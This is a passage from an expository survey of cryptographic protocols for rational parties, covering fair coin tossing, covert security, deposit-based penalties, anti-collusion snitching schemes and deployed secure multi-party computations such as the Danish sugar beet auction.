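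Cooperation is also easier to explain if players' payoffs fall when they use more computation or memory. In a longer version of the paper, Halpern and Pass (2008) return to the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, where reasoning backwards from the end destroys cooperation. Suppose Alice plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying Bob's previous move. Bob's best reply is to cooperate until the last round and then cheat, which gains him 2. But he has to count the rounds to know when to cheat. If each round matters 10% less than the one before, a gain of 2 in round 50 is worth only about 0.01 at the start. If the memory needed for counting lowers his payoff by more than that, he plays tit-for-tat too.

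Halpern and Pass's model can also reduce a player's utility for replacing the recommended program with another, so it can include Katz's suggestion that some players follow protocols out of laziness.

Their main definition is universal implementation. A protocol universally implements a trusted party if running the protocol is an equilibrium in every game in which using the trusted party honestly is an equilibrium. The strong version also requires that any group that would rather do nothing than use the trusted party has nothing noticeable to gain by joining the protocol.

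The definition does not mention privacy but includes it, because for anything a protocol might leak, some game rewards Bob for learning it. This depends on computation having a cost. In Canetti's example, Alice and Bob announce their inputs *x* and *y* to compute *g*(*x* ⊕ *y*), where *g* is infeasible to invert. If computation had no cost, Bob could work out *x* from the result anyway (provided that *g* gives different results for different numbers), so the announcement would tell him nothing new. When computation has a cost, the announcement saves him an enormous amount of work.

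Halpern and Pass proved that strong universal implementation is equivalent to a variant of the cryptographic definition, called precise secure computation, under certain conditions, mainly that players never prefer to compute more. The usual definition limits only the simulator's worst-case running time, but the precise version requires the simulator to take about as long as the attacker in every run. If an attack usually takes a second and occasionally a day, an ordinary simulator may take a day every time. An attack that is usually quick in the protocol would then correspond to a slow one in the ideal world, and the two would have different utilities.

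The proof from security to equilibrium extends the carry-over argument to payoffs that also depend on the computation the programs use. For the other direction, Halpern and Pass start with an insecure protocol, for which there must be an attack and a test that distinguishes the attack from anything a simulator produces. They build a game in which the test decides a player's payoff. A player who stays out gets a fixed payoff, set so high that no strategy can beat it when there is a trusted party. But in the real protocol, the attack passes the test more often than any simulator could, so it gives a higher payoff than staying out. The protocol therefore isn't a strong universal implementation.

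The player in this game wants only to pass a test, which hardly describes anyone's real motives. The equivalence needs such players because it covers essentially every game. Katz had observed that treating players as malicious is to some extent like treating their utilities as unknown, and the theorem makes this precise. Halpern and Pass admit that the theorem may look like a negative result, since assuming that players are rational does not make protocols easier to design if their motives could be anything. They respond by considering fewer games. A designer may know that the players prefer to compute less, do not want to be caught cheating, or do not mind revealing part of their inputs. Simpler protocols might then be enough, and some impossibility results might no longer apply.

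The theorem also assumes that running the protocol takes the players no more effort than using the trusted party. Real protocols take more, so Halpern and Pass suggest measuring effort coarsely, for instance by ignoring steps up to some limit. The theorem then does not cover a party that skips a tedious check to save a little effort.

### Putting a price on attacks

A designer who knows roughly what attacks are worth can use rational protocol design, a framework by Garay and colleagues that treats design as a game between the designer and an attacker. The designer moves first and publishes a protocol for the honest parties. The attacker reads it and then decides which parties to corrupt and what they should do. The designer loses whatever the attacker gains.

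To measure the attacker's gain, Garay and colleagues weaken the trusted party so that it obeys two extra commands from the simulator. One breaks privacy by revealing the result for inputs that the simulator chooses for the corrupted parties, while the honest parties get nothing. The other breaks correctness by replacing the result. The attacker's payoff rises by γ<sub>p</sub> for breaking privacy and γ<sub>c</sub> for breaking correctness, and falls by γ<sub>$</sub> for each party it corrupts. A simulator could use the commands unnecessarily, so an attack's payoff is the lowest payoff among the simulators that successfully simulate it. A protocol is attack-payoff secure if no attack has a noticeably higher payoff than the attacker could get against the original trusted party.

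Suppose five parties compute something together and corrupting each one costs 10. The prices then determine whether an attack-payoff secure protocol exists:

| Privacy is worth | Correctness is worth | Is there a secure protocol for every function? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Any amount | Yes |
| 32 | 5 | Yes |
| 40 | 25 | No |

In the first case, the designer uses a protocol that is fully secure if most parties are honest and keeps the result correct even if they aren't. Corrupting one or two parties costs money and gains nothing. Corrupting three or more gains at most 25 and costs at least 30, so the attacker does best by corrupting no one. This requires only that γ<sub>p</sub> < ⌈n/2⌉γ<sub>$</sub>, where n is the number of parties.

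In the second case, that protocol would let the attacker spend 30 to corrupt three parties and gain 32. But a different protocol works whenever there is a number *t*, at least half of *n*, for which γ<sub>p</sub> + γ<sub>c</sub> < *t*γ<sub>$</sub> and γ<sub>c</sub> < (*n* − *t*)γ<sub>$</sub>. With *t* = 4, the conditions are 37 < 40 and 5 < 10. This protocol makes privacy harder to break and correctness easier to break, because breaking correctness is worth less to the attacker. In the third case, the attacker profits from corrupting either three parties to break privacy or two to break correctness, and Garay and colleagues show that some functions then have no attack-payoff secure protocol with polynomially many rounds.

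The first two cases put no limit on how many parties the attacker may corrupt, although no protocol can be fully secure for every function in the ordinary sense without an honest majority. The designer needs only upper and lower bounds on the prices. The result depends mostly on the corruption cost, so it is more convincing for servers that somebody must break into than for participants who would cheat for free.

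When no protocol can make attacks unprofitable, the designer can still look for the one that minimizes the attacker's profit. Suppose two parties compute a function, each kind of breach is worth 4 to the attacker, and corrupting a party costs 1. If Alice always gets her result first, the attacker can corrupt her, take the result and stop the protocol, for a profit of 3. Garay and colleagues instead have the parties compute shares of the result, along with a random choice of who will learn it first. The attacker has to corrupt someone before knowing the choice and succeeds only half the time, so the expected profit falls to 4/2 − 1 = 1. For some functions, no protocol can reduce it further.

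Designers who know the prices exactly can also remove the attacker's profit entirely for functions that have a partially fair protocol of the kind Katz suggested, with a bound of 1/*p*. They choose *p* large enough that the expected gain is smaller than the cost of corrupting a single party. The framework also has the composition theorem that many models of rational parties lack, so replacing an ideal broadcast channel with a fully secure protocol gives the attacker at most a negligible gain.

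Garay, Katz and colleagues (2015), in *How Fair is Your Protocol?*, used the same approach to compare protocols that are not completely fair. Earlier definitions of partial fairness mostly set a standard that a protocol either met or did not. Garay, Katz and colleagues instead assigned a utility to an attacker who wants to break fairness, and called one protocol fairer than another if it limits this attacker to a smaller gain. They found the fairest protocols in this sense for two parties and for larger groups, and proved that, for certain utilities, their notion is stricter than partial fairness with a bound of 1/*p*.

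### Coin tosses that nobody wants to spoil

Cleve proved that completely fair coin tossing is impossible by showing that a party can bias the coin, but the bias need not favour that party. Suppose Alice and Bob use Blum's protocol to decide who gets a prize, and whoever quits or fails to open a commitment loses. Alice can still bias the coin by quitting, but only towards Bob. If both want the prize, neither has a reason to cheat.

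Chung, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Game Theoretic Notions of Fairness in Multi-Party Coin Toss*, asked what happens with more parties. Each party publicly prefers 0 or 1 and gets a utility of 1 if the coin lands that way and 0 otherwise. They defined three kinds of fairness, which are the same for two parties but not for larger groups:

- Maximin fairness means that no coalition can lower an honest party's expected utility.
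- Cooperative-strategy-proof fairness, or CSP fairness, means that no coalition can raise its members' total expected utility.
- Strong Nash fairness means that no coalition can raise the expected utility of every member.

Suppose there are at least three parties, not all with the same preference, and a coalition may include everyone but one. Chung and colleagues found the following:

| | One party against all the others | At least two parties on each side |
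|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Only if cheats can do no more than stop early | Impossible |
| CSP | Possible | Impossible |
| Strong Nash | Possible | Possible |

Having one supporter of each side play Blum's game on behalf of everyone achieves strong Nash fairness. With three parties that want 1 and two that want 0, however, this protocol is not CSP-fair. The player for 0 could join two supporters of 1 and quit, which would raise the three parties' combined payoff from an average of 1½ to 2. The two winners could then pay the player for 0 for quitting. Strong Nash fairness does not count this deal as a violation because the player for 0 is worse off before any payment.

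If only one party wants 0, a different protocol achieves CSP fairness. Everyone commits to a random bit, the lone supporter of 0 opens first, and then the others open. If any supporter of 1 refuses, the result is 0. Otherwise it is the exclusive-or of the opened bits. The lone supporter must choose whether to open without having seen the other bits. The supporters of 1 see more before they choose, but by quitting they can only force a 0, which they don't want. If the lone supporter joins two or more of them, the coalition as a whole prefers 1 and still can't force it.

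The impossibility result for CSP fairness allows coalitions of everyone but one. In 2022, Wu, Asharov and Shi, in *A Complete Characterization of Game-Theoretically Fair, Multi-Party Coin Toss*, worked out exactly how large a coalition a CSP-fair protocol can withstand. Let *n*₁ be the number of parties on the larger side and *n*₀ the number on the smaller. If *n*₁ is at least 2.5 times *n*₀, the limit is *n*₁ − ⌊*n*₀/2⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For more balanced groups, a different formula applies. With twelve parties, the limits are:

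| How the parties divide | Largest coalition a CSP-fair protocol can withstand |
|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 |
| 7 and 5 | 6 |
| 8 and 4 | 6 |
| 9 and 3 | 8 |
| 10 and 2 | 9 |
| 11 and 1 | 11 |

An ordinary completely fair protocol for twelve parties withstands coalitions of up to five. Taking the parties' preferences into account raises this limit by only one when the sides are fairly even, but by much more when one side is far larger. The limits hold for malicious coalitions, and larger coalitions can defeat any protocol merely by having members quit. For maximin fairness, Wu and colleagues found little improvement on an honest majority. They also note that CSP fairness doesn't rule out empty threats, because it rests on Nash equilibrium. If the attacker's utility is the coalition's total payoff, CSP fairness fits the framework of rational protocol design.

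### Larger choices and private preferences

Later protocols handle more than two outcomes. Thyagarajan, Wu and Soni (2024) gave game-theoretically fair protocols for coins with any number of sides, including biased ones. They found that combining several fair two-sided tosses does not always give a fair many-sided one, so game-theoretic fairness does not compose as easily as cryptographic security. Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Game-Theoretically Fair Coin Toss with Arbitrary Preferences*, allow each party to value every outcome differently and still achieve CSP fairness against coalitions of more than half the parties.

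Electing a leader is easier if everyone wants to be chosen. The parties play Blum's game in pairs in a knockout tournament, and anyone who quits is eliminated. With eight parties, an honest one wins each of three rounds with probability at least one half, so its chance of becoming leader is at least 1/8, however many of the others collude. In *On the (Im)possibility of Game-Theoretically Fair Leader Election Protocols*, Klein, Komargodski and Zhu (2025) proved that to be exactly fair, even against fairly small coalitions, protocols built on commitments need a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of parties, as the tournament's does.

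Nearly all these protocols rely on limits to the attacker's computing power. Liu-Zhang, Masserova and colleagues (2026), in *Game Theory Does Not Always Help*, proved that without such limits, game-theoretic fairness is impossible once half the parties may be corrupted, except in a group of four where all but one want the same result. Without a broadcast channel, it is impossible even with those limits once a third may be corrupted, except in a similar case with six parties.

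*Game-Theoretically Fair Distributed Coin Tossing With Private Preferences* (Branco, Soni and colleagues, 2025) defines security using an ideal world that includes the parties' preferences. The trusted party always gives the honest parties a result, which is a fair coin if nobody deviates and a coin that lowers the coalition's expected utility if a coalition deviates. A protocol that is secure under this definition makes cheating unprofitable and, unlike earlier protocols, keeps the honest parties' preferences secret. To stop parties from lying about their preferences, a certifying authority checks each party's preference and publishes only the totals. The parties therefore still have to trust the authority with their preferences, but not with the coin toss.

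## 2007 to 2026: making cheating detectable and expensive

Designers of protocols for rational parties usually take the parties' preferences as given and look for rules that such parties would follow. They can also make cheating less worthwhile by giving honest parties a good chance of catching cheats and penalizing those who are caught.

### Cheats who fear being caught

In 2007 Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, looked for a middle ground between semi-honest and malicious parties. Protocols against semi-honest parties were fast but offered little protection, and hardly any protocol against malicious parties was fast enough to use. Aumann and Lindell argued that many companies and politicians would cheat if they could get away with it but could not risk the embarrassment of being caught, and called such attackers covert adversaries. In their protocols, the honest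 parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. When they don't detect it, the cheating may succeed completely.

Aumann and Lindell's definition of security against covert adversaries ties the probability of detection to the probability of cheating, and it covers every efficient adversary, whatever risks it is willing to take. If it protected only against adversaries whose messages nobody can tell from an honest party's, it would promise nothing against one that accepts a one-in-a-million risk of detection. It also could not require the honest parties to detect cheating in half of all runs, because an adversary who cheats in one run out of a hundred gives them something to detect in only 1% of runs.

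They do this by adding an option to the ideal world. In the strongest of their three versions, it works as follows:

1. A corrupted party may send the trusted party the message "cheat" instead of an input.
2. With probability ε, the trusted party tells everyone that this party has cheated, and the execution ends.
3. With probability 1 − ε, the honest parties hear nothing of it. The adversary learns all their inputs and chooses their outputs.

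If nobody sends the message, the execution continues as in security with abort, except that the honest parties also learn who aborted. The adversary has to decide whether to cheat before it learns anything about the others' inputs or the result, so it cannot choose to cheat only when they make cheating worthwhile. If ε is 1, cheating always fails, and the definition is equivalent to security with abort against malicious parties.

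The honest parties must never accuse one another, but they may treat a party that stops halfway as a cheat, even if its computer crashed. Aumann and Lindell reply that a party can save its inputs, random bits and messages to disk and resume after a crash. A crash that also destroyed the disk at the critical moment would be very suspicious.

Their main protocol adapts Yao's garbled circuits. Alice prepares two garbled circuits instead of one. Bob picks one at random, and she opens it so he can check that it computes the right function. This reveals nothing about her input, because she has not yet sent the keys for it. They then use the other circuit for the computation. If Alice has tampered with one circuit, perhaps so that it outputs Bob's input, he catches her half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten circuits, of which Bob checks nine, ε is 9/10.

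Alice could try to get around the check by building a circuit with two sets of keys, one that makes it compute the right function and one that makes it compute something else. She would give Bob the first set for a circuit he checks and the second for the one he uses. To prevent this, she has to commit to the keys for her input when she sends the circuits, and Bob gets the keys for his own input before he receives any circuit.

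### When cheating does not pay

Say that successful cheating is worth *G* more to Alice than following the protocol, and that being caught costs her a penalty *P*. If she cheats, she gains *G* with probability 1 − ε and loses *P* with probability ε. Cheating therefore does not pay if

(1 − ε)*G* < ε*P*.

If she could gain 100, the penalty must be above 100 when ε is 1/2, but only above about 11 when ε is 0.9. With *k* circuits, ε is 1 − 1/*k*, so the condition becomes *P* > *G*/(*k* − 1). The parties can make up for a small penalty with more computing. With 101 circuits, a penalty just above 1 is enough.

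The inequality applies when a cheater who is caught gains nothing, as in the strongest version of the definition. In the next weaker version, the trusted party gives the cheater the honest parties' inputs even when it announces the cheating. If Alice only wants to read the inputs, she gains 100 whether or not she is caught, and the condition becomes *G* < ε*P*. The penalty must be above 200 when ε is 1/2, above 111 when ε is 0.9, and above 100 even when detection is certain.

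The idea of weighing the gain from an offence against the expected penalty goes back to the economist Gary Becker, but people do not always respond to penalties as it predicts. *SoK* (Azouvi and Hicks, 2019), a survey of game theory for cryptocurrencies, describes an experiment in which nurseries began to fine parents who collected their children late. Parents treated the fine as the price of extra childcare and came even later, and they continued to do so after the nurseries dropped the fine. Covert adversaries are supposed to fear embarrassment, and a small fine could likewise replace that fear with a weaker deterrent.

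### Evidence that outsiders can check

Being caught does Alice little harm if only Bob knows. Bob may be certain that she cheated, for instance because she refuses to open a circuit, but outsiders can't tell whether he is making it up. In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi therefore proposed publicly verifiable covert security. Under this definition, an honest party that detects cheating also obtains a certificate that anybody can check, and no one can produce a certificate against an honest party.

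Even if Alice has to sign her messages, she can quit once she knows that Bob will check the bad circuit, before signing anything that incriminates her. In Asharov and Orlandi's protocol, Bob receives the openings and her signatures through a form of oblivious transfer, so she cannot find out which circuits he is checking until he has the evidence.

Schwartzbach (2021), in *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing*, used such certificates to impose financial penalties. Each party first pays a deposit into a smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. The contract runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. After the computation, it returns each party's deposit unless somebody has presented a valid certificate against that party. Faust and co-authors designed contracts of this kind in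 the same year but, as Schwartzbach notes, did not formally analyse the incentives these contracts create.

Schwartzbach showed that, with suitable deposits, any party that deviates from the protocol loses at least a chosen amount δ. This margin allows for motives not counted in the utilities, such as spite or revenge. The deposits grow in proportion to δ/ε. Schwartzbach also proved that the largest penalty must grow in proportion to δ under any scheme that never pays out more than it takes in.

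This does not contradict Halpern and Teague's proof that selfish parties won't finish a protocol with a known last round. In their model, a party's utility depends only on who learns the secret, so nothing can compensate it for sharing. Schwartzbach assumes that every outcome has a monetary value, so a large enough fine can make quitting worse than finishing.

Deposits can deter cheating even when the evidence is unreliable. In one of Schwartzbach's examples, a buyer and a seller each deposit the price of an item, say 100. If the buyer complains that the item never came, an arbitrator decides who is lying, and the liar loses the deposit. Suppose the arbitrator is wrong 10% of the time. A buyer who complains falsely then saves 100 10% of the time and loses the deposit of 100 the other 90%, for an average loss of 80. If the arbitrator were wrong half the time, the average loss would be zero,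 and the deposit would not deter false complaints.

### A deposit that a quitter loses

Fining parties for quitting is an older idea, and it needs no certificate, because everyone can see that a message did not arrive. In 2014 two groups, Andrychowicz and co-authors and Bentov and Kumaresan, used the cryptocurrency Bitcoin for this purpose. In Bentov and Kumaresan's method for two parties, Alice and Bob first run a protocol that is secure with abort. It splits the result into two shares, one for each of them, and gives both parties a fingerprint of each share, with which anyone can recognise the share but not work it out. They then exchange the shares as follows:

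1. Alice locks 100 on the blockchain. Bob can claim it by publishing both shares by Wednesday. Otherwise it goes back to her.
2. Bob locks 100. Alice can claim it by publishing her share by Tuesday. Otherwise it goes back to him.
3. Alice publishes her share and collects Bob's 100. Bob now knows the result.
4. Bob publishes both shares and collects Alice's 100. Alice now knows the result too, and both have their money back.

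If Bob takes the result and quits after step 3, Alice keeps his 100 and gets her own back on Wednesday. If Alice quits before step 3, nobody learns the result and nobody loses money. Bob cannot collect her money without locking his own, because she won't publish her share until he has locked it. If the result must stay private, the protocol can mask it beforehand with a random number that only Alice and Bob know.

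Bob can still be the only one to learn the result, so the protocol does not achieve complete fairness, which Cleve's theorem rules out in general. But he loses his deposit if he quits. With the earlier utilities, learning the result alone is worth 10 to him and learning it together is worth 2. Quitting leaves him with 10 minus the deposit, so he finishes if the deposit is above 8. The protocol needs no dummy iterations, and the parties can know which step is last, because Bob prefers to publish at that step and Alice can count on that. The parties do rely on the computers that maintain the ledger to process their claims in time.

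### Collusion that leaves no trace

Deposits and certificates make it possible to punish parties for what they do in the protocol. But a group larger than the threshold can follow the protocol exactly and still reconstruct the secret by combining its shares in private. The dealer never finds out, and so can't prove it to anyone.

In threshold decryption, a committee shares a key so that any large enough group of members, called a quorum, can read encrypted messages. In *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out that a quorum can sell a working key that does not reveal who sold it, for what they call a "risk-free profit". They design systems in which the key can be traced to its sellers. In *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*, Goyal, Jain and Partap (2025) study a similar defence against groups below the threshold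 that build their shares into a device and sell it.

Tracing works only if there is a key or a device to examine. Colluders could instead reconstruct the secret with a secure multi-party computation of their own, in which each enters a share without revealing it to the others. They would learn what they wanted about the secret and hold no evidence against each other. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) addresses this attack. Having the dealer sign the shares, so that holding someone else's signed share proves collusion, would not stop it, because the colluders could leave out the signatures. A malicious dealer could also frame an innocent holder.

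Their solution uses a task that is easy for one computer but very slow inside a secure computation. A hash function, which produces fingerprints like those in the deposit example, has no algebraic structure that would let parties calculate on shares efficiently. In secret sharing with snitching, recovering the secret requires an enormous number of hashes. Colluders who want the secret in time have to let one of them do the hashing on a single machine, and the list of numbers that this machine has hashed proves that they colluded. The scheme works as follows:

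1. The shareholders pay deposits into a smart contract that acts as a judge.
2. The dealer distributes the shares and sets a time before which nobody may reconstruct the secret.
3. If a colluder turns informer before then, the list of hashed numbers goes to the judge, which confiscates the deposit of another colluder.

Dziembowski and colleagues proved that if the shareholders illegally obtain information about the secret with some probability, then at least one of them can incriminate another with almost the same probability. They also proved that nobody can incriminate an honest shareholder, even if the dealer and all the other shareholders conspire. The judge's deadline matters because the list is no longer evidence of cheating once everyone may legally recover the secret.

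The proof assumes that the colluders can compute only a limited number of hashes inside a secure computation while the protocol runs. It also assumes that no single party controls enough shares to recover the secret alone. Shareholders who would never betray one another count as a single party, so the scheme protects only against colluders who distrust each other.

Only somebody who took part in the collusion has the evidence, so an honest shareholder cannot inform on anyone. The colluders may also choose one member at random to do all the hashing, and then only that member has the evidence. The designer has to persuade selfish parties not to send their shares, and one of them to inform on the others if they do, whereas in rational secret sharing the designer had to persuade them to send their shares.

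### Rewards and retaliation

Dziembowski and colleagues left the design of rewards for whistleblowers to others. Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues (2025) worked out how to set them in *Breaking Omertà*. Suppose ten shareholders could each gain 100 by colluding, but only if all ten take part. Each pays a deposit of 101. If anyone reports the plot, all ten lose their deposits. A lone whistleblower receives a reward of 109, but if two or more come forward, nobody gets a reward.

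If everyone else keeps quiet, a colluder gains 100 by also keeping quiet and 100 − 101 + 109 = 108 by informing, so silence is unstable. Once somebody informs, at least nine colluders end up with 100 − 101 = −1, which is worse than never having joined. They can foresee this, so they do not collude.

The colluders can respond with a smart contract of their own. Each puts in another 9, which their contract destroys if anybody informs. Informing now yields 99 instead of 108, so all ten keep quiet and collude. Kelkar and colleagues call this smart collusion and note that colluders have the advantage of moving last, because the designer has to publish the rules first.

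A larger deposit makes retaliation much more expensive. Suppose each shareholder deposits 201, and a lone whistleblower receives 2,009, almost all the money. The colluders' contract must then hold more than 900 from at least one of them to stop anyone from informing, or to make the whistleblower share the reward so that nobody ends up worse off for having joined. In general, if *n* colluders each gain *V* and each deposit slightly more than *V* + γ, the scheme withstands retaliation deposits of up to (*n* − 1)γ. With a thousand colluders, adding $1,000 to each shareholder's deposit means that each colluder would need about a million dollars for the retaliation deposit.

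No deposit is safe against every retaliation contract. If the designer collects *D* from each of *n* colluders, a retaliation deposit of (*n* − 1)*D* each is always enough to keep them quiet, even if whistleblowers are anonymous and their proof names every colluder. The contract destroys all the retaliation deposits whenever somebody informs, so it works without identifying the informer.

There is an exception for permanent services with passing customers, such as a group of servers that secretly sells a customer more than the rules allow. The designer can keep the servers' deposits locked for as long as they offer the service. A customer who got their money back from the servers could inform the next day, so the servers would have to hold it just as long to keep the customer quiet, and few customers would accept that.

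Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) strengthened the cryptography of snitching in a similar direction. Their model lets the colluders use a trusted third party, such as a smart contract, to reconstruct the secret, and the scheme still produces evidence. The honest parties also no longer have to compute hashes inside a secure computation, as they did in the 2024 scheme. Kelkar and colleagues object that this model allows only one way of retaliating.

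### A leak that keeps paying

The gain from collusion also depends on how long the stolen information stays useful. A committee might decrypt financial transactions only after fixing their order, so that nobody can trade ahead of them. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers a quorum of such a committee that sells its ability to decrypt. If the committee uses the same key for years, the buyer can also read every later batch.

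Lin and colleagues proved that a one-time penalty deters the sale of early access if and only if it covers the value of all the periods that a single leak opens. Suppose early access is worth 100 per period, and each period counts 1% less than the one before. The sale is then worth 100/(1 − 0.99) = 10,000 under a permanent key, and 100 if each leak opens only one period. If any seven members can sell access and a larger group earns no more, each member has to stake about 1,430 in the first case and about 14 in the second. Under a permanent key, no fixed penalty would be enough if the service never ended and later periods counted as much as the present one.

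These are expected penalties. If the authorities trace the sellers only half the time, the fine has to be twice as high, because the sellers keep the buyer's money whether or not they are traced. The result also assumes that every sale becomes public and that the sellers then lose their places on the committee. Changing the key helps only if members do not already hold shares that work in later periods, because they could sell those.

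### Outside profits and unknown gains

All these calculations include only the gains that the designer knows about. Ford and Böhme argued in 2019 that assuming rational participants is self-defeating in open systems, which anybody can join, because participants can also profit outside the system. For example, somebody could bet that a cryptocurrency will fall and then attack the system that runs on it. An attack that loses money under the protocol's own rules may then be rational, so the designer again has to account for malicious parties.

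The deterrence inequality shows how much an outside payment matters. Suppose Alice can gain 100 by cheating, the penalty is 150 and ε is 1/2, so cheating costs her 25 on average. If a rival pays her 30 to cheat, and she keeps the money even when Bob catches her, cheating becomes profitable. With an outside payment *B*, the condition is

(1 − ε)*G* + *B* < ε*P*.

For a payment of 100, the penalty has to be above 300. Schwartzbach's margin δ can cover outside payments up to a known size if deposits are larger, but no finite deposit covers unlimited payments. Covert security does not depend on what Alice wants, so Bob still catches her with probability ε even if somebody is bribing her, though this may no longer deter her.

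Large deposits tie up money and put honest parties at risk. Dziembowski and colleagues report that people consider it impractical to make users forfeit a deposit for failing to open a commitment, partly because a user could lose money through a broken internet connection. Under the reward mechanism of Kelkar and colleagues, all shareholders lose their deposits even if only some of them collude.

Sometimes the designer can estimate the gain from cheating. If a committee guards a cryptocurrency wallet worth *W*, and any *t* members can steal the contents, each thief gets *W*/*t*. When the designer doesn't know the value, Kelkar and colleagues propose letting the client state it. The client pays a premium, the committee's deposits rise accordingly, and if somebody proves collusion, the client receives compensation up to the stated value.

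A client might exaggerate the insured value and conspire with the committee to collect the compensation. Kelkar and colleagues reply that this cannot be profitable, because the money comes out of the committee's own deposits. That holds if the whole committee conspires, but it can fail if only some members do. Suppose each of ten members has deposited 200, and four of them conspire with Alice, who has insured a wallet for 400. When one of the four informs, the mechanism takes all ten deposits, pays the informer about 800 and pays Alice 400. The informer's reward roughly covers the four's lost deposits, and the contents of the wallet have only moved from Alice to her accomplices. The group therefore gains about 400 at the expense of the six innocent members. To prevent this, the scheme needs evidence that identifies the culprits, or some other way to protect the innocent members' deposits.

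For some services, nobody can put a figure on the gain from cheating. Kelkar and colleagues note that if a committee signs documents as a notary, a client who gets it to sign two conflicting documents could gain almost any amount, and even the client may not know in advance how much.

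## 2008 to 2026: who runs these protocols and what keeps them to the rules

Three well-documented deployments used protocols without fines. Their designers assumed the computing servers would be semi-honest and relied on whatever reasons the operators already had for not colluding.

### An auction run by opposed parties

In *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?*, Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues say they believe the first large-scale use of secure multi-party computation was an auction in January 2008, in which Danish farmers traded contracts to grow sugar beet. The contracts were with Danisco, the only company in Denmark that processed the crop. The EU had cut its support for sugar beet, so the contracts urgently needed to move to the farms where growing it was most profitable. Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and the auctioneer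 had to find the price at which supply matched demand.

Danisco was not acceptable as sole auctioneer because a bid reveals a farmer's finances and productivity, which the company could have exploited when it renegotiated its contracts. The farmers' association, DKS, could not run the auction alone either, because some contracts served as security for farmers' debts to Danisco. Hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive. So Danisco, DKS and SIMAP, the research project behind the system, ran one server each.

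The farmers' software encrypted the bids so that each server could work out only its own Shamir share of them. Demand falls and supply rises with the price, so the servers could halve the range of possible prices with each comparison, and about twelve comparisons were enough. They could announce each result because it could be worked out from the final price. The computation took about half an hour, according to ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, and about 25,000 tons of production rights were traded among 1,229 bidders.

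The security proof allows for any number of semi-honest bidders but only one semi-honest server. Any two servers together held the keys needed to read every bid. Danisco had the most to gain from reading the bids, and DKS represented the farmers, who would have been hurt by it, so the farmers' privacy depended mainly on SIMAP not helping Danisco. The protocol could not have prevented SIMAP from helping, but doing so would have discredited the researchers' own demonstration.

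Bogetoft and colleagues report that none of the three operators seriously suspected the others of an active attack, and that none wanted the responsibility of storing the bids. They write that semi-honest security lets an operator "choose not to know" the data. This gives an operator a reason to follow the protocol, since nobody can blame it for leaking data it has never seen, but only if it fears that blame more than it wants the data.

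The designers also developed a version that protects against malicious bidders, but did not use it because it needed longer numbers and extra checks. To cheat, a bidder would have had to take the bidding software apart and write his own, and bidders had an interest in the auction working.

In a survey after bidding, 78% of the farmers who responded agreed that it was important to keep the bids confidential, 18% did not know and 3% disagreed. Bogetoft and colleagues acknowledge that most farmers would have no idea what secure computation is. The survey does not show whether anyone would have cheated. Bogetoft and colleagues point out that fear of Danisco reading the bids could have changed how farmers bid and made the result worse. Hiding the bids gave farmers one less reason to enter false ones.

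### Law and reputation

*Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that had no such pair of opponents to rely on. The authors built it for the Boston Women's Workforce Council, which wanted to measure wage gaps in and around Boston. In two rounds, in 2015 and 2016, between 40 and 70 employers entered what they paid their staff by gender and type of job, and the Council learned only the totals.

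The Council shares the computing with a research institute at Boston University, the Hariri Institute. Suppose three employers have payrolls of 120, 300 and 80, and all arithmetic is modulo 1,000:

1. Each employer adds a random number, called a mask, to its payroll. If the masks are 640, 910 and 255, the Institute receives 760, 210 and 335.
2. Each employer also sends its mask, encrypted so that only the Council can read it.
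3. The Institute adds up the masked payrolls and gives the Council the sum, 305.
4. The Council adds up the masks, which gives 805, and subtracts this from 305. The result is −500, which is 500 modulo 1,000, the true total.

The Institute never sees a mask, and the Council never sees a masked payroll. If they compared their numbers, they could subtract 640 from 760 and learn the first employer's payroll. The guarantee therefore holds against one semi-honest party, as long as the two do not collude.

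Lapets and colleagues argue that this is enough because neither the Council nor the Institute has a clear incentive to cheat. The Council wanted the study to succeed, the Institute depends on its reputation for integrity, and employers' private data would be a legal liability for both. Their threat model, they write, "leverages the incentives provided by existing privacy law". They chose two operators within reach of American courts over an existing service with three, partly because that service's servers were outside the United States and American employers might not know what they could do if its operators colluded.

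A court can act only if someone discovers the collusion, and two operators who compare numbers in private leave no trace in the protocol. The employers' inputs are even harder to check. The web form warns about implausible entries, but the system deliberately does not link a payroll to the company that sent it, so an employer could understate its wage gap without anyone noticing.

Massachusetts employers can no longer choose whether to take part. The state chose Boston University to build the data platform for a wage-equity law signed in 2024, as Callahan (2025) reports in *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, and employers now supply their data to comply with that law.

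In Estonia, two of the three operators were public bodies. In *Students and Taxes*, Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues (2016) linked ten million tax records with over 600,000 records of university studies to find out whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate on time. Tax secrecy prevented the tax board from handing over individual incomes. The usual alternative was to release incomes only for groups of at least three similar people, but in a parallel study this lost 10% to 30% of the sample, depending on the group.

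The state's Information System Authority, the finance ministry's IT centre and Cybernetica, the company that developed the software, each ran a server in its own data centre. The protocol again protected the data from one semi-honest server. These operators had less reason to distrust one another than Danisco and the farmers did, and the tax board belongs to the finance ministry. The project relied more on formal controls. The data owners, operators and statisticians signed contracts, the tax board helped to audit the code, and the data protection authority approved the system after a long review.

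Bogdanov and colleagues also had to persuade the operators to commit resources to a study that other people had commissioned. The carry-over argument does not account for the resources operators must commit.

### Keys that one company holds

Companies also split the keys they use to sign payments or software among several servers, so that a large enough group of them can sign together but no server ever holds the whole key. If one company owns all the servers, the threat is a hacker rather than collusion, and splitting the key doesn't protect customers from the company.

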